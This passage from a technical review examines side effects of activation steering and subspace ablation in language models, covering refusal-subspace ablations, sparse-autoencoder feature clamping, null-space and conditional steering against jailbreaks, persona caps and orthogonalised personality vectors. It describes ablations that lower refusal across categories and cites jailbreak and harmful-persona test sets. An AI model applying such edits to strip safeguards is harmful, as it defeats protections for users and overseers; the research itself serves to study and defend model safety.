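None of these measurements includes a general benchmark or generated text, so we don't know how much capability the model loses at each rank. Wang and colleagues generated text, and it started to become incoherent when they ablated three or five directions.

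### Why the side effects are almost as large as the target effect

The table gives the full rank-2 results for Gemma, including details that the averages leave out. Each row is a subspace that Sharma and colleagues ablated, and each column is a category of request on which they measured the change in the margin. A negative number means less refusal.

| Ablated subspace | Harmful | Copyright | Deception | Sexual | Policy |
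|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Copyright | +2.85 | +3.84 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.44 |
| Deception | −6.99 | −7.25 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.86 |
| Sexual | +1.31 | +0.31 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.70 |
| Policy | −6.71 | −8.73 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.17 |

The choice of subspace accounts for about 99% of the variance in the table, and the category of request for less than 1%. Each edit therefore pushed the model towards refusing or complying in general. Two of the five edits made refusal more likely, even for the category they targeted. The averages ignore the sign of the change, so they count these increases as target effects.

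A linear approximation explains the pattern. Suppose the margin is roughly wᵀh plus a constant, where w describes how strongly each direction in the activation affects the margin. Ablating a subspace with orthonormal directions b₁, …, bₖ then changes the margin by

Δm = −wᵀPh = −Σᵢ (wᵀbᵢ)(bᵢᵀh)

Each direction contributes to the change in margin by its influence on the margin, wᵀbᵢ, times the activation's coordinate along it, bᵢᵀh, and only the coordinate depends on the prompt. If all the prompts have similar coordinates, the margin changes by a similar amount for all of them, and selectivity is close to 1. Similar coordinates are likely here because the prompts share a template. The edit also sets the coordinates to zero instead of to their mean, which shifts every prompt's margin by the same amount.

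Each extra direction adds a product to the sum. Products with opposite signs can cancel, so the target effect can fall slightly as the rank rises, as it did between ranks 2 and 3. Under this approximation, the second direction also did more collateral damage than the first. If the first changed the other categories by 1.2 on average and both together changed them by 3.8, the second must have changed them by at least 2.6. The number of directions alone can't explain an increase like this.

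The researchers repeated the experiment on sycophancy, with separate subspaces for statements about geography, history, mathematics, science and matters of opinion. Their rank-2 results give a selectivity of 1.11 in Gemma-2-9B, 1.04 in Llama-3-8B and 0.96 in Mistral-7B. They didn't measure how ablating a refusal subspace affects sycophancy, and that test might have given higher selectivity.

### Random subspaces

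As a control, Sharma and colleagues drew 15 random planes at each of the last twelve layers of three models. In Llama-3-8B, the learned subspaces changed the margin of their own category by 4.06 on average, compared with 0.013 for the random planes, a ratio of 319. The ratio was 198 in Gemma-2-9B and 147 in Mistral-7B.

The damage from an ablation depends more on which directions it removes than on how many. Ablating a random plane has little effect because it removes so little of the activation. On average, ablating k random directions removes a fraction k/d of an activation's squared length, where d is the activation's dimension. With k = 2 and d = 4,096, this is 0.05%, and the ablation moves the activation by only about 2% of its length. It also removes an average of 0.05% of the variance across prompts, whereas principal components are the directions along which the examples vary most.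 If two learned directions removed 10% of the squared length, it would take about 410 random ones to remove as much.

The control matches the learned edit's rank but not how far it moves the activation, so part of the gap may reflect a larger displacement rather than directions that matter specifically for refusal. The ratio also varies with depth, ranging from 11 to 366 across the twelve layers in Mistral-7B.

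*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) split steering vectors for selected attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B into two components, one that its method keeps and one that it discards. At the same norm, the discarded component steered the model about as well as the kept one, but it did much more damage to the model's general performance and to the heads' focus on the tokens they normally attend to.

### Overlap and alignment with the decision

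Sharma and colleagues explain collateral effects by two geometric quantities. The first is the overlap between the subspaces of two categories, A and B:

overlap(A, B) = (1/k) ‖V_AᵀV_B‖²

Here V_A and V_B hold the orthonormal directions of each subspace, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For example, the plane of the first and second axes and the plane of the first and third axes share one of their two directions, so their overlap is 0.5. Two random planes in 4,096 dimensions have an average overlap of 2/4,096, or about 0.0005.

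The second quantity is the angle between a category's subspace and the decision subspace. To find the decision subspace, the researchers pooled the differences from all categories, computed their principal components and kept the two most correlated with the REFUSE–COMPLY margin. They removed these two directions before measuring overlap because they expected a shared decision signal to make all categories look alike. The removal lowered the average overlap from 0.83 to 0.67 in Llama-3-8B but raised it slightly in the other two models.

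On their account, the overlap between subspaces determines which categories can affect one another, and a small angle to the decision subspace makes those effects strong. Some results fit. In Gemma, the subspaces for deception and sexual content have an overlap of 0.69, and ablating the deception subspace lowered the margin on sexual requests by 7.55. But ablating the sexual content subspace raised the margin on deceptive requests by 1.03. Overlap can't explain this difference, because it is the same whichever subspace is ablated.

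Overlap is also a weak predictor of the size of the collateral effect across all pairs of categories. The correlation was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.21 in Mistral-7B, so overlap explains about 18%, 3% and 5% of the variance. On a second set of harmful requests, Gemma's subspace for sexual content had an overlap of at most 0.10 with any other category, but ablating it lowered the margin by 3.7 to 4.2 on all eight categories.

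A subspace's alignment with the decision subspace doesn't reliably predict the effect of ablating it. In Mistral-7B, the subspace for deception was the closest to the decision subspace, at 35 degrees, but ablating it changed the margin by less than 0.6. The subspace for sexual content was 56 degrees away, and ablating it changed the margin by 16 to 18. In Gemma, the closest subspace was the one for copyright, and ablating it increased refusal. In its discussion of larger models, the paper associates larger angles with stronger effects in several of them, which contradicts its main account.

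In the linear approximation, the change in the margin depends on both the ablated direction's alignment with w and the size of the activation's coordinate along that direction. If w has length 1, ablating a direction 20 degrees from w changes the margin by 0.94 when the coordinate is 1, while ablating a direction 60 degrees from w changes it by 5 when the coordinate is 10. The approximation also allows the effect of subspace A on category B to differ from the effect of subspace B on category A, because the first depends on the activations of B and the second on those of A.

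### Side effects of a single vector

A single steering vector also has side effects, so they are the baseline for judging the collateral damage from several directions. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured them for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They applied each vector at five strengths that left the text intact. A judge model scored every response on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4, and the researchers fitted a line relating each score to the strength.

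Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full range of strengths, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. The number of side effects varied widely between vectors. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

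Many of these side effects follow one dominant axis, from elaborate to terse responses, which explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix of effects. Toward the elaborate end, behaviours such as initiative and depth of explanation rise together while concision falls. When Ong and colleagues removed this axis, about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged, so it is only part of the explanation.

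Similarity between vectors predicted the effects poorly here too, and the best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variance. When steering either of two behaviors significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict how much it would change refusal. Estimating how the unedited model would carry a vector to later layers worked better, giving the right sign for 68% to 78% of the effects that the researchers flagged as major.

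Capability cost is a separate question. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set a limit on the accuracy that a model may lose and looked for the strongest steering within it. The experiment used difference-of-means vectors for seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and steered each behaviour in both directions, which gave 56 cases. For each strength, Raj calculated

C(α) = minₖ (lower confidence bound of the accuracy change on benchmark k)

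over three benchmarks of general knowledge, science and common sense. A strength was acceptable if C(α) was no lower than minus the limit. The best strength at each limit traces a frontier between control and capability.

When accuracy could fall by at most one percentage point, 32 of the 56 cases allowed no steering. Of the other 24, only 9 kept both their effect and their accuracy on new data. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 kept both, and with five points, 43 of 56 did. The one-point results partly reflect noise. If an edit flips 8% of 1,500 answers, with as many gains as losses, the standard error of the accuracy change is about 0.7 points, so the lower confidence bound is more than one point below zero even though the edit did no net harm.

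Staying within the three-point limit on three benchmarks didn't protect other abilities. Accuracy on school mathematics, which the limit didn't cover, fell by 10.2 points on average, though the test had only 64 questions and only 14 of the 56 cases showed a clear loss. Perplexity on encyclopedia text rose by 6.6%. Steering also worked less well in free text than on multiple-choice questions. Steering towards hallucination raised the judge's score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4, but so did steering away from it.

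### Clamping sparse autoencoder features

Let zᵢ be the strength of feature i in a sparse autoencoder, and dᵢ its direction in activation space. Clamping features to chosen values cᵢ gives

h′ = h + Σᵢ (cᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ

if the edit keeps the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Clamping several features moves the activation in several directions, and the amounts depend on which features were active.

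Clamping even one feature can do a lot of collateral damage. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found five features that affect refusal in the small model Phi-3 Mini. In their main tests, they clamped only the most effective one, to 10 or 12. The table compares the results, in percentages, with those from a system prompt that asks the model to consider safety.

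| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

The model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals don't explain the lost accuracy. The edit was at layer 6 and kept the part of the activations that the autoencoder couldn't rebuild, so reconstruction errors don't explain it either. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that features for refusal are entangled with general abilities. The loss also grew steeply with the strength of the edit. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased the refusal rate on unsafe prompts by 5 percentage points and lowered mathematics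 accuracy by 34 points.

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) compared different numbers of features. They tried to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in two small Gemma models, and tested only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. They selected features that were active on hazardous biology text but rarely on ordinary text, and set each one to a fixed negative value whenever it was active.

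Feature activations had to be clamped to negative values. For one biology feature, clamping to zero had no effect on a sample question, but clamping to about −20 made the model choose a wrong answer with more than 99% probability. Ablating a feature by setting it to zero can therefore fail even when setting it to a negative value works.

Clamping 10, 20 or 50 features in Gemma 2 2B suppressed much of the model's biology knowledge. Clamping 10 worked best because it increased prediction loss on ordinary web text less than clamping 20 or 50. The number of features made no clear difference to performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions. Clamping did more damage on these questions than a method that retrains some of the weights, but it seemed to add less loss on web text.

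Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the specific directions mattered by replacing each feature's direction with that of a random feature, while keeping the same rule for when to intervene. In Gemma 2 2B, this suppressed much less knowledge and added more loss, but in the older Gemma 2B it worked as well as the original directions. In the older model, any large enough intervention at the right tokens may have worked.

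*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) shows that steering several features can affect outputs differently from steering one, even when both edits change the activation's length and direction by similar amounts. Steering a single feature at −1,000 made the activation 1.57 times as long and gave it a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the original. Steering three related features together at −500 made it 1.50 times as long, with the same cosine similarity. The outputs still differed, and the joint edit reduced responses to every type of prompt to placeholder text. At +500, the joint edit put the features' characteristic words into 89% of responses to unrelated control prompts, compared with 3% without steering.

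More recent results show that steering a single feature can also reduce accuracy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time, chosen because they seemed related to reasoning. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On competition mathematics, it fell from 26.7% to 20.0% and 10.0% for two features and didn't change for the third. The mathematics scores are consistent with a test of only 30 problems, so the drop to 20.0% could be a difference of two answers.

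### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of rank 1 with rank k should use the same method for finding directions and the same reference value for both edits, and tune their strengths separately. A weak principal component at rank 1 or an untuned ablation at rank 2 makes the comparison unfair. The result should also be a curve across strengths instead of a single point, because which edit does better can change with strength, as it may have done in the test on deception. Raj's frontier is one way to do this, and shows which rank gives the larger target effect for each allowed loss of capability. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) instead compares methods at settings that change the model's output distribution by the same amount.

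Random subspaces of equal rank test whether the learned directions matter, but they are a weak control for ablation because removing them hardly moves the activation. Scaling up the random displacement until it is as long as the learned one makes the control stricter. If a learned plane removes 10% of the activation's squared length at d = 4,096, the multiplier is about 14. A random second direction can also test what the extra dimension contributes. Vu and Nguyen tried this for rotation by pairing the refusal direction with a random axis. Control of refusal became noticeably worse in most of their six models, even though the plane still contained the refusal direction, so the choice of second axis affected the result.

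Edits of equal length can still disrupt a model by different amounts, as the joint steering of three features showed. Raj therefore also matched random directions to each steering vector by off-target effect. The experiment adjusted the strength of the random directions until they changed next-token predictions on prompts for the other six behaviours as much as the steering vector did, to within 10% as measured by KL divergence. The learned vectors changed the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three types of control, including vectors from the same examples with randomly flipped labels, stayed near zero. The same adjustment would show whether a rank-k edit has a larger effect on its target than a random rank-k edit that disturbs other behaviours equally.

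Researchers should choose rank, layer and strength on one set of prompts and report results on another. Raj fixed all settings before the final test and ruled out a new search if the test failed. This matters more as k grows, because there are more settings to tune. The final test should also include benchmarks and free-form text not used in tuning, since protecting three benchmarks didn't protect mathematics.

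Ratios can mislead when an edit changes the denominator. Suppose a model is given prompts that contradict its memory, and it follows the prompt on 50 of 100 questions and its memory on the other 50. After an edit, it follows the prompt on 40 and its memory on 10, and gives neither answer on 50. Among the questions where it gives either answer, the share on which it follows the prompt rises from 50% to 80%, although it follows the prompt less often overall. Gupta and Gupta (2026) studied such conflicts in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* and found that this problem changed one of their estimates by a factor of four.

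To avoid this, Gupta and Gupta chose the questions before the edit and divided by the same number of questions afterwards. They also reported how many answers improved and how many got worse, because an average can hide harm to individual prompts. Selectivity, the ratio of the intended effect to the side effect, can also mislead. A rank-1 edit with effects of 0.2 and 0.1 has a selectivity of 2, while a rank-2 edit with effects of 4.0 and 3.0 has a selectivity of 1.33, but the rank-1 edit barely changes the model. Reporting both effects, along with any loss of capability, makes this clear.

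## What reduces the damage of a multi-direction edit?

Some of the damage from an edit comes from changing activations on prompts where the model already behaves as intended. Null-space constraints, conditional steering and caps are meant to leave those activations unchanged. Other damage comes from directions that affect more than one behaviour, and a common remedy is to make the edited direction perpendicular to the directions of the behaviours to be protected. The affine reset reduces damage by choosing a better reference value, and the filter used by Xenos and colleagues reduces it by cleaning the vector. Researchers have tested nearly all of these remedies only on edits that move the activation along one direction.

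### Leaving ordinary prompts unchanged

A fixed steering vector towards refusal moves harmless prompts as far as harmful ones. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replaced it with a vector that depends on the activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the strength and Δ is a d × d matrix. They chose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for benign prompts and close to a refusal vector r for malicious ones, in three steps:

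1. Put the last-token activations of benign prompts in the columns of a matrix H and compute the eigenvectors of HHᵀ. If an eigenvector has eigenvalue zero, every benign activation has a coordinate of zero along it.
2. Put these eigenvectors in the columns of a matrix U and form the projector N = UUᵀ. Since Nh = 0 for every benign activation in the sample, any matrix of the form Δ = MN leaves those activations unchanged.
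3. Choose M by least squares so that MNh is as close as possible to r for the malicious activations, with a penalty on large entries. This problem has an exact solution, so it needs no gradient descent.

The directions in step 1 form the null space of the benign activations. In practice, Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero, so benign activations still move slightly.

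Because the target is the same vector r for every malicious prompt, the solution has the form Δ = rwᵀ, where w is a vector in the null space. The edit is then

h′ = h + λ(wᵀh)r

The null space can have many dimensions, but the activation moves only along r. The number wᵀh determines how far.

Suppose the benign activations are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), so the null space is the third axis. The malicious activations are (2, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2), and r = (4, 0, 0). Without the penalty, least squares gives w = (0, 0, 0.5). At λ = 1, the malicious activation (2, 1, 2) moves by r to (6, 1, 2), while the benign activation (2, 1, 0) doesn't move. A new benign prompt at (2, 1, 0.2) moves by a tenth of r. A malicious prompt at (5, 1, 0) doesn't move, because it differs from the benign prompts only in the first two coordinates, where w is zero.

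Sheng and colleagues tested the edit on 100 harmful questions, each disguised by seven kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They also averaged the scores on four general benchmarks, which cover harmless questions that sound dangerous, instruction following, and two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives both results in percent. The fixed vector is the same r, applied to every prompt.

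| Model | Measure | No edit | Fixed vector | Conditional steering | Null-space edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreaks resisted | 48.0 | 100.0 | 80.6 | 91.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General benchmarks | 67.1 | 29.1 | 30.2 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreaks resisted | 20.6 | 100.0 | 67.3 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General benchmarks | 77.6 | 19.7 | 30.1 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Jailbreaks resisted | 24.7 | 99.4 | 73.0 | 98.2 |
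| Gemma-2-9B | General benchmarks | 63.8 | 2.4 | 25.3 | 62.4 |

The fixed vector and the null-space edit push along the same direction, so most of the fixed vector's damage came from applying it to prompts that didn't need it. The null-space edit did worst on requests written in cipher, possibly because they have only a small coordinate along w. Llama resisted 63% of these attacks with the null-space edit and 100% with the fixed vector.

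*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports a less favourable result for the null-space edit. Its own method multiplies the shift at each token by a single gate value that depends on the activation. In its comparison on three models, this gate gave a better trade-off between steering and general knowledge than the null-space edit, which degraded most on Qwen 2.5 7B. That model lost less than two points in Sheng and colleagues' own test. The comparison used a new implementation of the null-space edit, based on Sheng and colleagues' paper, so differences in tuning could explain the disagreement.

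The constraint protects only prompts whose activations resemble the benign sample, so it doesn't address the spillover between kinds of refusal that Sharma and colleagues measured. Requests about copyright and deception can both lie outside the benign subspace, and an edit meant for one can then shift the other's activations just as far. The constraint also doesn't make the vector r any cleaner on prompts where the edit acts. Wollschläger and colleagues' penalty on changed harmless answers has a similar aim and limit, but it works through training on the model's outputs.

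### Steering only when a condition is met

Instead of scaling the shift, one can switch it on and off. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors, a behaviour vector v that the edit adds and a condition vector c that decides whether to add it:

1. Run prompts that meet the condition and prompts that don't, and average each prompt's activations over all its tokens. Centre these averages and take their first principal component as c.
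2. For a new prompt, compute the cosine similarity between the activation h and its projection onto c.
3. If the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold, add αv from then on. Otherwise add nothing.

A grid search picks the layer, the threshold and whether to steer above or below it, choosing the combination that best separates the two sets of prompts. In the 8-billion-parameter model Hermes 2 Pro, the best rule was to steer when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048. The basic similarity equals the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, so it can't distinguish activations on opposite sides of the origin. For c = (1, 0), both (3, 4) and (−3, 4) score 0.6. Lee and colleagues also apply tanh to the projection to make the score more predictable.

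They tested the method with a condition vector for harmful requests on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table gives refusal rates in percent for three of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

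The harmless test prompts came from the same collection of general instructions as the harmless examples used to build the condition vector, so the test didn't show how the switch handles unfamiliar prompts. With conditional steering, all three models in Sheng and colleagues' benchmarks scored 0% on both sets of mathematics problems. They think the switch classified the problems as malicious. The same Llama model still answered 90% of the harmless questions that sound dangerous, so the damage fell almost entirely on particular kinds of prompt. With a switch, a misclassified prompt receives the full vector, whereas the null-space edit would move it in proportion to wᵀh.

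Several conditions can control one edit. Lee and colleagues built condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning, and combined them with rules such as "if hate speech or legal opinion, then refuse". They could also reverse the test, so that the model answered questions on only one subject. The reversed test worked better for subjects that differ more from the others, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions. Combining rules that strengthen refusal in some categories with rules that weaken it in others was less reliable, because the conditions could conflict.

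### Changing only extreme values

A cap changes only coordinates beyond its limit, so it needs no separate condition for when to act. *The Assistant Axis* sets a lower limit along one direction. That direction is the model's average activation when it answers as its usual assistant, minus its average activation when it plays other characters. The researchers started from a list of 275 characters, including a consultant, a pirate and a ghost.

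They recorded the coordinate in 912,000 responses and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as limits. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. The usual assistant's average response has about the same value, so the edit probably also moves many ordinary responses, though mostly by small amounts.

The main test used 1,100 prompts that make a model adopt a persona likely to go along with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B without lowering performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These figures may be optimistic because the researchers chose the layers and the limit using the same prompts and benchmarks. They then checked the settings on a few long conversations.

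One axis also can't capture everything that makes a persona harmful. In Qwen 3 32B, the angel and demon characters were about equally far from the usual assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Across characters, position on the axis correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model).

There seems to be no published test of a cap on several directions at once. Meek and colleagues apply each cap or floor to a single direction. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a cap to repair activations that another edit has already steered. It finds a direction for coherent English at each layer and pulls the activation back towards that direction when their cosine similarity falls too low. This targets incoherent text directly, but it also uses only one direction per layer.

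The geometry of personas suggests that extending a cap to more directions would be difficult. In *The Assistant Axis*, explaining 70% of the variation between characters took between 4 and 19 principal components. The usual assistant lies almost at the edge of the range along the first component, so a one-sided limit makes sense there. Along the next nine components it lies well inside the range, so keeping the model near it would require an upper and a lower limit on each. More limits also affect more activations. If each limit changed 25% of activations independently of the others, five limits would change 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76% of them.

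### Making directions perpendicular to other behaviours

To stop an edit from affecting a second behaviour, one can remove that behaviour's direction b̂ from the steering vector:

v′ = v − (b̂ᵀv)b̂

For example, a vector that makes a model less sycophantic might also make it ignore good arguments. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) therefore tests a vector for unjustified agreement after removing the direction for changing one's mind on good evidence. The paper calls this a preliminary test and uses only one dataset.

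With several behaviours, the result depends on how their vectors are made orthogonal. Take v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The Gram–Schmidt procedure keeps v₁ and turns v₂ into (0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the original v₂. Starting with v₂ would keep v₂ and change v₁ instead. Symmetric orthonormalisation changes both vectors equally, giving (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), each with a similarity of 0.95 to its original.

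Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, compared several such procedures on the Big Five personality traits in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They steered one trait at a time, upwards and downwards, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the responses on all five traits from 1 to 5. The effect on a trait is its average rating after upward steering minus its average rating after downward steering. The table gives the effect on the steered trait and the largest effect on any other trait in Llama, before and after symmetric orthonormalisation.

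| Steered trait | Own effect, original | Largest other effect, original | Own effect, perpendicular | Largest other effect, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
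| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Making the directions exactly perpendicular reduced the largest effect on a non-target trait only from 3.08 to 2.86 on average in Llama, and from 2.62 to 2.24 in Ministral. Steering openness with the perpendicular vector changed extraversion by 3.0, slightly more than it changed openness.

Fluency also fell. For openness in Llama, the fluency score after steering upwards was 5.0 with the original vector and about 4.4 with the perpendicular one. After steering downwards, it was 3.8 with the original and about 2.8 with the perpendicular one. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the procedure removes shared components that the model needs for fluent text. The original scores come from their earlier paper, so other differences between the experiments may contribute.

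Gram–Schmidt did much worse. Steering conscientiousness upwards in Llama lowered it by 3.0 points, and steering extraversion upwards lowered it by 3.1. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the procedure handles the traits. But in their diagnostics, one direction has a similarity of −1.00 to its original, so it was reversed. The QR decomposition they used can flip signs, so some of the failure may be a sign error.

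### Why perpendicular directions still interfere

The direction that separates two sets of prompts may not be the direction that later layers use. Suppose adding a vector changes behaviour B by that vector's component along w = (0.6, 0.8), while the difference of means for B points along b̂ = (1, 0). The steering vector v = (0.8, 0.6) changes B by 0.96. Making v perpendicular to b̂ and scaling it back to length 1 gives (0, 1), which still changes B by 0.80. Making v perpendicular to w would remove the effect on B but shorten v from length 1 to 0.28.

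A low cosine similarity is also weak evidence that two vectors act independently. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) added random perpendicular unit vectors to steering vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment, and the steering results changed by only 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations on average. Suppose two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and a different vector of length 1 that has no effect on the model is added to each. If the added vectors are perpendicular to both originals and to each other, the similarity falls to 0.4 while the effects on the model stay the same.

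Two experiments with nearly perpendicular directions fit this explanation. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. The highest similarity between any two vectors was 0.086, yet steering one trait changed others, as if all five vectors moved the model along one axis of agency. In their refusal experiments, Sharma and colleagues ablated a subspace that overlapped very little with the others, and the margin still changed for all of them.

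Some of the spillover may occur because the behaviours overlap. A reply that sounds warm and open also tends to sound less anxious, and a judge model will rate it that way whichever vector produced it. The spillover also varies in size. In *PERSONA* (2026), a vector for nervousness raised that trait by 83.8 points and the related trait of carelessness by only 15.4.

Choosing another layer changes which attributes interfere but doesn't solve the problem. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the same two attributes could have nearly perpendicular vectors at one layer and strongly opposed ones at another.

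Correcting for overlap is more useful when several vectors act at the same time, because their shared component otherwise adds up. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) transforms the subspace so that steering one attribute changes only that attribute's coordinate. In one of its examples, the attributes coordination and power have a correlation of 0.87. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.87, raising one coordinate by 1 without changing the other requires a displacement of length 1/√(1 − 0.87²) ≈ 2.0, compared with 1 when the other coordinate is free to change.

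*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains the vectors for several traits one after another to reduce interference. Adding independently trained vectors made perplexity rise steeply before the personality changed much. With the sequentially trained vectors, it stayed low even at high strengths. This is consistent with the loss of fluency that Bhandari and colleagues report, because they steered one trait at a time, so no component shared between vectors could add up.

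### Tests with more than one edited direction

Some of these methods use several directions, but not to move the activation.

| Remedy | Where several directions enter | Directions in which one edit moves the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Null-space constraint | The benign subspace that the edit ignores | One |
| Conditional steering | The conditions that switch the edit on | One per layer |
| Cap | Nowhere | One per layer |
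| Perpendicular personality vectors | Five traits, steered separately | One |

None of these experiments compares a rank-1 edit with a rank-k edit, so they don't show that the remedies reduce the damage of high-rank edits. Under the null-space constraint, Δ could have a higher rank if different malicious prompts had different target vectors, and it would still send every benign activation in the sample to zero. It is an open question whether such an edit would disturb other behaviours less than an unconstrained one.

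Three experiments come closer, but each leaves out part of the comparison. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* varied the number of protected refusal dimensions, but it still edited with a single vector. Farrell and colleagues edited along many directions by clamping 10 to 50 features, but they always clamped a feature only when it was active, so their results don't show how much that condition helped. Sharma and colleagues ablated subspaces of different ranks, but they didn't repeat the ablations after making the subspaces perpendicular.
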